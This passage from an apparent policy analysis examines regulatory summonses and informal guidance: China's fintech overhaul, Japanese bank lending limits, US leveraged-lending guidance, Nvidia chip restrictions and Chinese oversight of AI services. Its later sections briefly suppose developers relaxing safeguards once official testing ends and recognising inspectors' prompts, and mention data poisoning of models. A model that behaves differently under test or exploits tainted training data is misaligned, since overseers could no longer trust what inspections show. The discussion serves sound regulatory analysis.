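The securities regulator announced that most of the outstanding problems in platforms' financial businesses "have been rectified", though this was again officials' assessment of their own campaign. Ant said its corrections were complete, but Caixin's *Ant Group Hit With $984 Million Fine as Years-Long Overhaul Wraps Up* (2023) reported that the company still had to work out how to get its holding-company licence, more than two years after agreeing to apply for one.

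### What moved Ant

The fine can't have caused changes that came before it, except to the extent that Ant expected it. It was also small for Ant, at less than 3 per cent of the money the company had hoped to raise in 2020. Fortune (2023) compares it with a profit of 9.6 billion yuan in a single quarter. If Ant had considered only the fine, it might well have paid it and kept its old business.

Investors evidently saw the fine as good news. Fortune reported that shares in Alibaba rose sharply in New York, as did shares in Tencent, which regulators fined 2.99 billion yuan on the same day. One fund manager said that "scrutiny looks likely to be over". Investors had feared an open-ended restriction on growth, and a fine of a known size seemed to end it.

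The talks probably contributed most to the separation of payments from loans and the shrinking of Yu'e Bao, because regulators made those demands in the talks. The lending rules better explain the pressure to hold more capital. Even on payments, though, Ant was negotiating just after its listing had been stopped, with officials who controlled its licences. Its compliance fits the view that talks need sanctions behind them, but the case can't show whether talks alone would have worked.

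Regulators were also slow to reward Ant. Under the enforcement pyramid, officials ease off when a firm cooperates, but in July 2023 it was still uncertain whether Ant would revive its listing. A company in that position may doubt that further cooperation will help it.

### Thirteen more platforms

Some of Ant's competitors had seen what happened to it and changed before regulators summoned them. Tudor-Ackroyd reports in *China's online lender Lufax recalibrates business model* that Lufax cut its loan rates to 24 per cent a year and planned to carry 20 per cent of the credit risk itself by the end of June 2021. It was asking regulators whether it would have to carry 30 per cent. But the state news agency Xinhua complained that platforms had taken a "wait-and-see attitude" after the action against Ant, according to KrASIA's *China's regulator clamps down harder on fintech*.

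On 29 April 2021 the same four regulators summoned 13 platforms, including Lufax, 360 DigiTech and the financial businesses of Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com, Meituan and Didi. China Banking News lists the demands in full, and they largely repeated those made of Ant. By the next day the platforms had promised to draw up correction plans, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Fintech Platforms Vow to Correct Problems*.

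The central bank announced no deadlines, but Caixin's *China's Fintech Giants Get Until End 2022 to Overhaul Credit Reporting Business* (2021) reported them, citing unnamed sources. Ant and the 13 other companies had to submit plans by 30 June and restructure their financial services by the end of 2021, but had until the end of 2022 to change how they handled credit data. Without that leak, outsiders couldn't have known whether a company had missed a deadline.

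The demands differ greatly in how easily outsiders can check them.

| Demand | What outsiders can check | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a licence for every financial activity | Published licences | The record varies by company and activity |
| Form a financial holding company where required | Published licences | Ant's licence was unsettled in July 2023 |
| Send credit data through licensed agencies | Company reports to investors | 360 DigiTech uses two licensed agencies |
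| Cut improper links between payments and loans | The apps themselves | Industry bodies were still complaining about a related practice in December 2026 |
| Collect less personal data | Very little | Mostly visible only to inspectors |

Credit data is the most revealing item, because a formal rule on it had existed since 2013. A source close to the central bank told Caixin that nearly all the online platforms engaged in personal credit reporting were breaking that rule, so publishing it and making it binding had not been enough to change their behaviour. But compliance was difficult, because until December 2020 China had only two licensed personal credit reporting agencies, and they couldn't meet the demand for fast, accurate information. The central bank had been reluctant to license more. Better enforcement of the 2013 rule would have achieved little without another way for lenders to check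 borrowers.

At the time of the 2021 talks, the central bank had just licensed a third agency, part-owned by the financial arms of JD.com and Xiaomi, and officials were discussing with the companies what a lawful model might look like. Binding measures on credit reporting took effect on 1 January 2022. According to the People's Bank of China's *PBC Officials Answer Press Questions*, they cover platforms that help people obtain loans when that work amounts to credit reporting. The measures gave companies 18 months to comply, six months longer than the unpublished deadline from the talks. The talks started the work earlier, and the rule extended it to companies that regulators had never summoned.

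Corrections at 360 DigiTech, now called Qifu, took somewhere between one and three years. In 2022, after the restructuring deadline had passed, the company told investors that its corrections were still awaiting the regulators' final review. By April 2024 it considered them substantially complete, and regulators had moved it to routine supervision. The process took about as long as the two years in the earlier example of an AI statute, though companies can begin correcting straight after a talk.

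The summons also did little visible damage to 360 DigiTech's business. The company's revenue rose by 23 per cent in 2021 and its net income by 65 per cent. However, some of that growth predated the talk, and a company can correct its data practices without earning less.

### When a lending rule arrived

A formal rule had a much more obvious effect four years later. In October 2025 regulators tightened the rules on loans that banks make through online platforms. Every fee now counted towards the borrower's total cost, which could not exceed 24 per cent a year. In the first half of 2026, six listed platforms arranged 390 billion yuan of loans, down from 569 billion a year earlier, and their combined net profit fell by 72 per cent, according to 中新经纬's *6家上市助贷公司，上半年“放款”少了1789亿* (2026). Qifu's lending fell by 26 per cent. Caixin's *助贷新规冲击显现 七家上市平台业绩跳水、净利润最高跌95%* (2026) reported that Lufax, which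 is not one of the six, made a loss in the second quarter.

The analyst Wang Pengbo told 中新经纬 that platforms could no longer raise their income by charging separate service and guarantee fees. The rule also worked through the banks, which are few, licensed and used to supervision. China Daily's *Internet-facilitated lending entering new phase* (2026) describes banks and platforms forming fewer partnerships. A platform can't lend a bank's money after the bank has withdrawn, even if officials overlook the platform's fees.

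The comparison with the 2021 talks is imperfect because those were about licences, data and ownership more than price. Platforms had also become more cautious about risky borrowers. Lexin, one of the six, lent 8 per cent more than the year before. Lower profits don't prove that borrowers are better off, because some may have turned to more expensive lenders outside the system.

Payments and loans have been harder to separate. On 2 December 2026 two industry associations summoned more than 30 platforms and payment companies over "imperceptible borrowing", according to Caixin's *“无感借贷”整改不到位 30余家平台和支付机构被自律约谈* (2026). The associations said companies had not adequately corrected the problem. The phrase suggests loans that customers take out almost without noticing. Regulators had told Ant to stop a similar practice, embedding credit in payment products.

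The complaint suggests that five years of talks and fines had not removed the practice from the market, and neither had the published measures on marketing financial products online, which had taken effect only two months earlier. It doesn't prove that Ant or any of the 13 broke its 2021 promise, since the practice may have spread to other companies. The associations now plan to check each company's corrections, name violators and refer the worst cases to regulators. Those steps would make detection and escalation more likely.

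### Didi goes to New York

Didi had already attended talks about passenger safety when regulators summoned its financial arm in April 2021. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that one of the joint demands that day was stricter compliance when listing abroad. Didi was preparing a foreign listing at the time.

The demand did not forbid a listing, but according to The Wire China, regulators separately advised Didi against one. Didi listed on the New York Stock Exchange that summer anyway. The CAC responded with a cybersecurity review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. By the end of the year, Didi had announced that it would leave the exchange. The app's removal immediately cut Didi off from new customers, long before the review ended in a fine.

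The decision model can explain why Didi went ahead with the listing if Didi thought retaliation was unlikely. Didi's whole business depended on officials in China and the listing was impossible to hide, so the model seems to predict that it would wait. But if Didi put the chance of retaliation at one in ten, the loss from retaliation would have had to be ten times what the listing was worth before waiting made sense. Didi may have thought the chance was low because it had grown during the lenient years before the crackdown. It may also have taken the advice as a suggestion rather than an order.

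Officials also had less power over Didi than over Ant. Once the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing, Ant could not list there, whatever it thought of the regulators' demands. Many Chinese internet companies list abroad through an offshore company, and officials had no comparable way to stop Didi's sale in New York. They could only punish Didi after investors had bought the shares, which left the company room to gamble.

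Other companies could conclude that ignoring a regulator's advice may bring a heavy penalty even when no published rule requires them to follow it. A cautious company might then obey every hint, including foolish ones, or ask for written approval before doing anything important.

Besides this lesson, two measures would let officials stop a share sale abroad in advance, so that they would not have to hope a company took their advice. 360 DigiTech warned investors of the first in its report for 2021, saying that future sales abroad might need approval from the securities regulator or a filing with it. The second, described by Zhang, is the "golden share", a tiny state holding that comes with a board seat. Officials had begun using golden shares in online video companies, mainly to supervise content, but a state director could also veto a listing like Didi's.

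### The wider crackdown

A good event study would compare how companies and investors reacted on the day of a talk and on the day of a penalty. The closest available research examines a formal measure, the antitrust guidelines for platforms that took effect on 7 February 2021. Rong, Sokol and colleagues, in *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, studied 19,196 companies and 16,984 investments over the year before and the year after. They identified 41 industries in which six large platforms had a strong presence and compared them with 127 others:

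effect = (change in the 41 industries) − (change in the other 127)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all industries equally, such as a general fall in investment. Rong and colleagues found that venture capital investment fell in the 41 industries relative to the others, and concluded that the guidelines weakened competition instead of strengthening it.

The method can't separate the effect of the guidelines from the effects of everything else that happened to the same platforms that year. Regulators fined Alibaba in April 2021, summoned the 13 financial platforms three weeks later, punished Didi in the summer and fined Meituan in October. The April summons included the financial arms of five of the study's six platforms, and the sixth was Alibaba. The estimate is therefore better read as the effect of the whole campaign. Investors also had some warning of the campaign,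 because Pan Gongsheng, the central bank's deputy governor, had told reporters in December 2020 that party leaders wanted tougher action against monopolies.

Some companies also changed course without being penalised themselves. Tencent cut its stake in JD.com from 17 per cent to 2.3 per cent in December 2021, and the next month ByteDance disbanded its strategic investment department. Rong and colleagues list both moves alongside the fines. The companies may have feared being penalised next, though either could also have had commercial reasons. The intended benefit is hard to find. Zhang says that the competitive landscape "has hardly changed", that Alibaba and Didi lost only a little market share, and that new data rules burden small companies most.

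The campaign also made later threats harder to carry out. In December 2023 China's gaming regulator published draft rules. It expected little trouble because earlier versions had circulated among lawyers, but the market reacted very badly. Zhang argues that investors had become so nervous that agencies now had to be extremely cautious. Regulators who summoned a company in 2024 had much the same legal powers as they had over Didi, but more reason not to use them.

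## Does window guidance change what firms do or where they do it?

When officials discourage an activity, the firms they talk to may stop while others take over the business. This displacement is easiest to measure in bank lending, because central banks record how much each type of lender lends. Window guidance also has its longest history in bank lending, where the Bank of Japan used it for about 30 years before giving it up in 1991.

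### Japan's lending limits

The Bank of Japan collected figures on how much each bank had lent and borrowed, and told each bank at regular meetings how fast its lending could grow in the coming quarter. It mainly targeted the "city banks", large commercial banks that served big companies. No law required them to obey. The limits were less secret than most window guidance because newspapers and a bankers' magazine printed them. *From window guidance to interbank rates* (Angrick and Yoshino, 2018) uses those reports to reconstruct the limits.

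On paper, the city banks obeyed almost perfectly. Rhodes and Yoshino (2007), in *Japan's Monetary Policy Transition, 1955-2005*, found that from 1964, when their data begin, to about 1970, the banks' lending stayed within 1 per cent of the target in every quarter but one. The banks had good reasons to comply, because they relied on cheap loans that the Bank of Japan rationed and needed the finance ministry's permission to open branches. A bank that ignored its limit also risked being given a lower one in future. So although the banks had no legal duty to obey, they could be penalised if they didn't.

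Lending can closely match the limits even when the limits don't restrain the banks. When money was easy, the Bank of Japan largely approved whatever plans the banks submitted, so the limits mostly reflected what the banks already intended to lend. Periods of tight money are therefore more informative. *Japanese Corporate Investment and Bank of Japan Guidance of Commercial Bank Lending* (Hoshi, Scharfstein and Singleton, 1993) describes an early comparison by the economist Hugh Patrick. In the tight period of 1957–58, for every 100 yen by which the banks' expected lending differed from the central bank's forecast, their actual lending differed from it by 83 yen, compared with 153 yen the year before. Patrick concluded that the guidance was very effective, though tight money would probably have restrained the banks somewhat anyway.

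Banks could also hide loans. By 1990 the biggest city banks were each taking about a trillion yen of loans off their books at the end of every quarter to appear within their limits. The Bank of Japan knew, and told them to halve these loans by March 1991 and eliminate them by March 1993. The practice came to light two decades after the period of near-perfect compliance, so it doesn't discredit those earlier figures. But it shows that a bank can meet a target on the day officials check and exceed it for the rest of the quarter.

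### Where the loans went

Economists disagreed more about whether city banks' obedience changed total lending. In the 1970s Akiyoshi Horiuchi argued that it did not, as long as some other lenders had no limits. Japanese banks lend to one another overnight at an interest rate called the call rate. When city banks have to lend less to companies, they need to borrow less from other banks, so the call rate falls. Regional banks then earn less by lending to city banks, and lend more to companies instead. In Horiuchi's model this continues until regional banks have replaced all the lending that city banks cut. Horiuchi also examined lending by private financial institutions from 1963 to 1975, and found no significant slowdown when guidance was strict.

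Hidekazu Eguchi replied that a lower call rate also makes banks more willing to leave money idle, so the regional banks would replace only part of the lost credit. Hoshi and colleagues also objected that companies can't always switch lenders. Until the mid-1980s, regulations effectively stopped even large Japanese companies from issuing bonds. Their main alternative to a bank was an insurance company, which might know little about them.

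The figures for 1979 and 1980, when the limits were strict, suggest large but incomplete displacement. Insurers' lending to industry grew faster than that of any type of bank, but growth in total lending slowed. Hoshi and colleagues also found that when the share of business loans from lenders under guidance fell, companies' capital stock (their buildings and equipment) grew more slowly for about five quarters, even after allowing for changes in the call rate. The share is an imperfect measure of guidance, because an ordinary rise in the central bank's discount rate also affects city banks most, and the Bank of Japan raised that rate by 5.5 percentage points between April 1979 and April 1980.

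Window guidance seems to have hurt mainly companies without close ties to a bank. Hoshi and colleagues compared 103 manufacturers that belonged to a *keiretsu*, a group of companies with close ties to the same bank and insurers, with 23 independent ones. In 1979–80, an independent firm whose cash flow fell by 100 yen cut its investment by about 76 yen, compared with about 30 yen in other years. Investment by the group firms barely depended on their cash flow. However, the effect was strongest in the financial year ending in March 1979, when strict guidance covered only the last three months. Hoshi and colleagues accept that this casts some doubt on their explanation.

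Lending could move outside window guidance more easily as Japan freed its financial markets. Banks and insurers held 97 per cent of corporate debt in 1970 but only 60 per cent in 1990. Banks also set up separate lending companies, partly to avoid the guidance, according to Rhodes and Yoshino.

Angrick and Yoshino found a similar decline in China. The People's Bank of China doesn't publish limits for each bank, so they scored the descriptions of window guidance in its monetary policy reports, partly by reading them and partly with software. They then estimated how bank lending responded between 2000 and 2017. The effect was strong at first and weaker later, which they attribute to companies having more places to borrow. The scores depend on what the central bank chose to report, so they would miss an unreported telephone call to a single bank.

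### American loans to indebted companies

In March 2013 the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance to banks on leveraged loans. These loans go to companies that already have a lot of debt, often to pay for a takeover. Unlike most window guidance, this guidance was public, and the regulators had published a draft the year before. But it was only advice, with no legal force of its own.

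The advice was unusually specific. According to the law firm White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*, the regulators were concerned about most borrowers whose debt exceeded six times their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. They also expected a borrower to be able to repay either all its senior secured debt (which has the first claim on its assets) or half its total debt within five to seven years. A company that earned $100 million a year and planned to owe $650 million would exceed the six-times threshold. To meet the total-debt test, it would need to be able to repay $325 million within seven years, or about $46 million a year.

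If a loan failed these tests, examiners could classify it as a problem loan on the day the bank made it. They could then criticise the bank and lower its overall rating. This applied even to loans the bank meant to sell, because regulators worried about bad loans spreading through the financial system.

Banks responded more to a clarification of the guidance than to the guidance itself. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors had explained what they meant. The regulators published answers to frequently asked questions in November 2014, 20 months after the original text. The banks may have changed because the answers made clear what the guidance required, or because the answers persuaded them that examiners would enforce it. Some reports said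 that examiners had told banks to treat the guidance as binding.

All banks could read the same text, but the closely watched banks, which met examiners most often, responded most. This fits the view that pressure needs a credible sanction to work. However, large banks also arranged many of these loans and so had more to cut, which complicates the comparison.

Much of the business then moved to nonbanks, such as investment funds that make loans but don't take deposits. Kim and colleagues found no evidence that the nonbanks had laxer lending policies than the banks. But the nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new leveraged loans, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks.

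Suppose a nonbank makes a $100 million loan, using $60 million borrowed from a bank and $40 million from its investors. If the borrower fails and $30 million is lost, the investors bear all of it. If $50 million is lost, the bank loses $10 million. A bank that had made the loan itself would have lost the full amount in either case. The regulators could therefore have made banks safer without reducing the number of risky loans, although the protection is weaker if many of the nonbank's borrowers fail at once.

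In October 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2017), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act and that the regulators should have submitted it to Congress. That law covers general statements of policy as well as binding regulations, so the decision did not mean that banks had been legally required to follow the guidance. The regulators never submitted it. In February 2018 the heads of the Federal Reserve and the OCC stressed that banks were free to depart from it. That September the regulators announced that they would not punish banks for ignoring guidance, and in 2021 they wrote this into formal rules.

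The OCC and FDIC withdrew the leveraged-lending guidance on 5 December 2025, though the Federal Reserve had not yet done so. The two agencies blamed the guidance for a significant fall in banks' share of the market and for pushing loans "outside of the regulatory perimeter" (OCC and FDIC, 2025). They told each bank to set its own definition of a leveraged loan and promised to seek public comment before issuing any further guidance.

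Regulators who are abandoning a policy have a reason to emphasise its side effects, but Kim and colleagues also found that lending had moved to nonbanks. The statement does not show that total risky lending stayed the same, or how much of the nonbanks' growth after 2018 was still due to guidance that regulators had largely stopped enforcing.

### Nvidia chips

Chinese guidance on Nvidia chips was unusual in aiming for displacement, since officials hoped companies would buy processors from Huawei and other Chinese makers instead. American export controls already barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so it designed weaker ones for that market, including the H20.

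In 2024 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, but some companies ignored them and stockpiled chips. In August 2025 officials sent notices asking companies to justify buying H20s, and in September the CAC told companies to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for that market. Information about these steps comes mainly from reports by Bloomberg, the Financial Times and others, based on unnamed sources, so the exact wording and the number of companies involved are uncertain.

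The decision model explains why the early advice achieved so little. Good chips are very valuable to a company racing to train AI models, and the United States might have cut off the supply at any time. Officials had only discouraged the purchases, so the expected penalty was probably small. The 2025 notices made refusal riskier because a company had to explain itself in writing, or at least on request. The instruction to cancel orders was clearer still, and officials could check compliance by asking the company, its suppliers or customs.

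By 2026 the Chinese government was controlling imports directly. The US had approved sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, but China held them back. In July Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many it wanted and why. The total might be less than 200,000. Zafar (2026) reports in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* that this was less than half of what the companies had requested.

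| Date in 2026 | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Early July | Companies have requested more than twice the number that China may allow |
| 14 July | An American official tells Congress that only a "very small quantity" has reached mainland China and Hong Kong |
| Mid-August | ByteDance and Tencent have each received about 10,000 |

*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes the July statement by Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department. The August figures are from Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The requests suggest that nearly two years of official discouragement had not changed what the companies wanted, though a company that expects officials to cut its request may ask for more than it needs. The small deliveries show that the government could stop legal imports, but it used an import control to do so,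 so they are little evidence of whether guidance alone would have had the same effect.

The government also let the chips in because an imperfect substitute can hurt the firms that use it, a reason Japan's insurers would have recognised. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who thought Beijing wanted to temporarily ease companies' shortage of computing power for training while still pursuing self-sufficiency. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips had taken most of the home market by August. Official pressure probably contributed, but American export controls pushed buyers in the same direction, and the sales figures don't show how much each contributed.

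The new arrangement also covered where the chips could go. The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s, but James says most of them had to stay outside the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent had therefore brought in about a tenth of that maximum. Hong Kong was the obvious place for the rest, but *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the city lacked the electricity to run them.

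A company that trains a model on Nvidia chips in Hong Kong or abroad still depends on Nvidia. The restriction would protect Chinese chipmakers' sales to data centres on the mainland and might reduce worries about foreign hardware in sensitive places, but the company's engineers could keep writing software for Nvidia's products. The delivery figures leave out smuggled chips and computing power rented overseas, so they understate how much Chinese developers use Nvidia. American export controls gave companies a reason to use both routes before Chinese officials objected to the chips, so an increase in either would be weak evidence that the Chinese guidance had an effect.

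### Routes open to AI developers

The credit and chip cases suggest several ways in which a restriction on an AI model could move the danger elsewhere.

| Where the activity goes | Earlier example | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Another firm | Insurers lent more when Japanese banks lent less | Users switch to a developer that officials did not summon |
| A customer of the same firm | Banks lent to nonbanks that made leveraged loans | A developer supplies its model to a smaller company, which offers the restricted ability |
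| An affiliate or another product | Japanese banks set up lending companies | A developer restricts its chatbot but leaves the ability in its service for programmers |
| Another place | Chinese companies keep Nvidia chips outside the mainland | A developer trains or releases the model abroad |
| Another time | Japanese banks hid loans at the end of the quarter | A developer tightens its safeguards while officials are testing and relaxes them later |

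Displacement reduces the benefit of a restriction without necessarily cancelling it. Let A be the activity that stops at the summoned firm, B the part that reappears elsewhere, and h the harm from each unit in its new place compared with the old one. The real reduction in harm is then

A − h × B

In Horiuchi's model, B equals A and h is 1, so the guidance achieves nothing. In the leveraged-loan case, h may have been below 1, because the nonbanks' investors would absorb some losses before the banks did.

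For an AI model, h could be well above 1. A developer might block 1,000 requests a month for help with breaking into computer systems, and 400 of them might go to other models. If those models are less capable and do half as much harm per request, the restriction removes the equivalent of 800 requests. But if the 400 go to a model that people can download and run themselves, no company can watch for misuse or close an account. With an h of 2, the benefit would fall to the equivalent of 200 requests, and the restriction would do more harm than good if more than half the requests moved.

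The people who move to another model will also not be typical of those refused. A merely curious student may give up when a chatbot refuses, but a criminal who expects to make money will look for another model. Officials who count blocked requests will therefore tend to overestimate how much harm they have prevented.

Officials can limit some of this by summoning more companies. In 1973 the Bank of Japan extended its guidance to almost all the institutions it dealt with, including the larger foreign banks in Japan, which left borrowers with fewer alternatives. A government could likewise call in every frontier developer in its country and ask each to hold the companies that resell its model to the same guidance. It would have much less influence over developers abroad, and it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

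A restriction can give people time to prepare even if others will eventually make it useless. If the nearest unrestricted model is six months behind, a developer that holds back a dangerous ability gives hospitals and software companies up to six months to repair the flaws it could be used to exploit. Japanese companies, by comparison, took years to find good alternatives to bank loans, mostly because the government had restricted those alternatives too.

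## Do summonses work when compliance is hard to see? Algorithms and AI services in China

An official who tells a delivery platform to stop selling one-cent lunches can open the app to see whether it has. It is harder to check whether the platform has given riders more reasonable deadlines, because the app shows when lunch will arrive but not how the software chose that time or what happens to a rider who misses it. AI models are harder still to check, since even the developer can't be sure how a model will answer a question until someone asks it.

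Testing helps up to a point. If a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to one prompt in 1,000, an inspector who tries n random prompts will see at least one such answer with a probability of

1 − 0.999^n

If a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to one prompt in 1,000, an inspector has a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one such answer with 500 random prompts and a 95 per cent chance with 3,000. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 10 million prompts a day would give 10,000 forbidden answers daily. So d, the chance of detection in the decision model, depends partly on how many tests officials can run. Random prompts also miss faults that only a determined user would look for, and a developer that recognises the inspector's prompts can prepare for them.

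### Delivery deadlines and late fines

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu reported that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre food delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders were speeding and running red lights to keep up. In July 2021 SAMR and six other bodies published guidance telling platforms to "take the middle" rather than judge riders by the "strictest algorithm", and to relax their deadlines somewhat. The guidance did not specify a number of minutes.

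That September Meituan published an outline of how it estimated delivery times. Its software made four estimates and used the longest. If the estimates are 30, 34, 38 and 45 minutes, the rider gets 45. But if a later recalibration cuts every estimate by a fifth, the rider gets 36, and the software still follows the published rule. This could happen without bad intent, since software that learns from past deliveries will learn from riders who rushed.

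The CAC and three other authorities returned to platform algorithms in November 2024 with a campaign that ran until the following February. They told delivery platforms to stop shortening delivery times in ways that led to more late orders, traffic violations and accidents. Platforms also had to publish their rules for estimating times, calculating fees and planning routes, and give riders a way to appeal. During the campaign, Meituan said it would phase out fines for late deliveries by the end of 2025 and log riders off after 12 hours of work.

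Riders can see in their pay whether a platform has stopped fining them, but they can't easily check what replaces the fines. Suppose a rider used to lose 12 yuan a month in fines. If the platform instead deducts points for lateness, and a lower score means ten fewer orders at 5 yuan each, the rider loses 50 yuan although the platform has kept its promise. A tired rider can also get around the 12-hour limit by logging in to a competitor's app.

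Accidents per million orders and delivery deadlines collected from riders' own phones over several years would both be much better evidence of riders' conditions than any of these announcements. Total accidents would be misleading, because orders rose so much in the 2025 price war that accidents could have increased even if each delivery had become safer. SAMR's voluntary standard of December 2025 also covered couriers, so officials evidently did not consider the issue resolved.

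A formal Chinese rule in force since March 2022 covers software that recommends videos, ranks search results or dispatches workers, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The rule requires a switch that turns off personalised recommendations, and anyone can check whether the switch is there. It also forbids unreasonable price differences based on customers' habits, but to detect these an inspector would have to compare the prices many customers see at the same moment.

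### Filing numbers

Compliance with the rules on generative AI is much easier for officials to check. A company that offers the public a model capable of influencing opinion must file it with the CAC. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model registers the app with the CAC's local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had been filed and 955 apps registered, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

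Registration gives a talk a definite end, because the company either gets a registration number afterwards or it doesn't. In March 2026 the internet regulator in Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu province, summoned a company that had neither registered its AI app nor carried out the required safety evaluation (MLex, *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens*, 2026). Some of these violations are probably honest mistakes, which talks suit well. The lawyers 朱 and 吕 (2026) observe in *企业AI备案了吗？* that businesses adding a model to their customer service or training often give too little thought to whether they may launch it straight away.

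Regulators in Shanghai went further in 2025. Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that several generative AI services there had skipped their security assessments and produced content involving pornography, violence and money laundering. Officials required some of the companies to make extensive corrections and suspended their services pending a review.

A company that promises to fix its filter and stays online can take its time, but a suspended company loses customers until it satisfies the reviewers. This gives it a reason to show them evidence they could not easily have found on their own. How much this helps depends on what the reviewers ask for, and Li doesn't report what they tested before letting a service return.

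The same Shanghai campaign targeted six types of violation, including apps that undress people in photographs, unauthorised cloning of faces and voices, and unregistered AI services. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that the campaign removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents (chatbots or assistants that users build on a platform). An undressing app is easy to recognise from what it offers, but it is harder to identify a general chatbot that will do the same thing when a user phrases the request cleverly.

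### What the police found

The best evidence on whether filed services are safe comes from the Ministry of Public Security, which had local police inspect filed and registered models and services during 2026. 每经网's *公安部网安局* (2026) reports the ministry's finding, published on 6 December, that most operators were still focused on making the model "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable controls over the model's output and over how data moved and was used.

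The ministry warned that filing is a condition of entry and does not prove that a service is safe. It also said that an app needs its own assessment even if the underlying model has been filed. In the ministry's view, companies most often created a false appearance of compliance by buying security equipment they never used or announcing internal rules they never applied. Such nominal compliance would easily go undetected in a talk, since managers can truthfully tell officials that they have the equipment and the rules.

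These findings carry some weight because they reflect badly on a system that another part of the government runs. But the ministry also has an interest in showing that its own inspections are necessary, and the published conclusions omit the number of services inspected and the share that failed. They show that officials found the problem to be widespread, but not whether previously summoned services did better than the rest.

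The ministry's remedy is to make companies keep records. Companies should be able to trace where data came from and explain what they used it for. If they can't prove that they applied an internal rule, inspectors may treat the rule as evidence of mismanagement. This makes an unused policy worse for a company than no policy, which should discourage companies from writing rules just to show officials. It might also discourage a small company from writing down a good intention it isn't sure it can carry out.

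### The campaign of 2026

On 30 April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists among the campaign's targets disinformation, content that harms children, and "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI material with muddled logic. The campaign would also check whether large models had registered and how they reviewed content for safety.

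The CAC published its first results on 6 July, and 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reproduces them in full. The violations were failure to file or register, weak safety filters, missing labels on AI content, and "data poisoning", or planting misleading material where a model will learn from it or retrieve it. Officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, such as websites, apps and agents, and removed over 6 million posts and nine open-source datasets.

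| First phase of the campaign | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI products | More than 3,500 | More than 14,000 |
| Items of content removed | More than 960,000 | More than 6 million |
| Accounts | More than 3,700 | More than 26,000 |

The 2025 figures are from Jiang (2025), *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*. All three totals rose at least fourfold in a year. Chinese companies also released many more AI products in that time, and the two campaigns had somewhat different targets, so we can't tell from the increase whether the previous year's campaign deterred anyone.

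Summonses were one tool among several. Guangdong province combined them with automated searches, human review and visits to companies. Zhejiang province had companies improve how their models judged meaning and run frequent regression tests, in which engineers repeat the same prompts after every change to the model to see whether an old fault has come back. These tests suit the problem better than a promise, because a developer may fix a fault and unknowingly bring it back in a later version. They work best if officials keep some of the prompts secret.

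The July results also named five well-known companies, all as good examples. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) likewise lists them as having strengthened their safeguards.

| Company | What the CAC credited it with | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Checking the filing and labels of AI services in its app store | Looking up the numbers of the apps on sale |
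| Alibaba | Digital fingerprints and keyword blocks for illegal content | Trying altered copies of known illegal material |
| Zhipu | A review model that rechecks conversations whose purpose changes along the way | Long test conversations by people the company doesn't know |
| Xiyu (MiniMax) | Blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software | Test requests, and records of what the filter missed |
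| DeepSeek | Screening training data for samples that could secretly manipulate a model | Access to the data and the screening records |

An outsider could confirm Huawei's measure in an afternoon but would need DeepSeek's cooperation to confirm DeepSeek's. The CAC's announcement describes no test of any of the five and gives no error rates from before and after the changes. Officials may have run such tests without publishing them, but the public has only a list of measures. Public praise is also a reward, part of R in the decision model, and a company can earn it either by building a filter that works or by only describing one.

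The second phase, from July to the start of September, focused on content. According to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), officials removed another 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and some 2,400 websites and apps. Several sites had hosted AI agents with pornographic pictures and conversations. The CAC said that those who refused to correct the problem would face warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. These are the escalating sanctions that the third view recommends.

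Phone makers Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo did some of the inspecting by retesting samples of apps already in their stores. This makes detection more likely without requiring more officials, and a store can remove an app at once. But Huawei also sells its own AI services, so it has an interest in how strictly it treats other companies' services.

### Labels and personal data

Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required companies to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. An official can check a generator by requesting a picture and looking for the label. Officials have a much harder time finding an unlabelled video that somebody made elsewhere, cropped and uploaded as real footage, so the rule works best on the companies that were already easiest to supervise.

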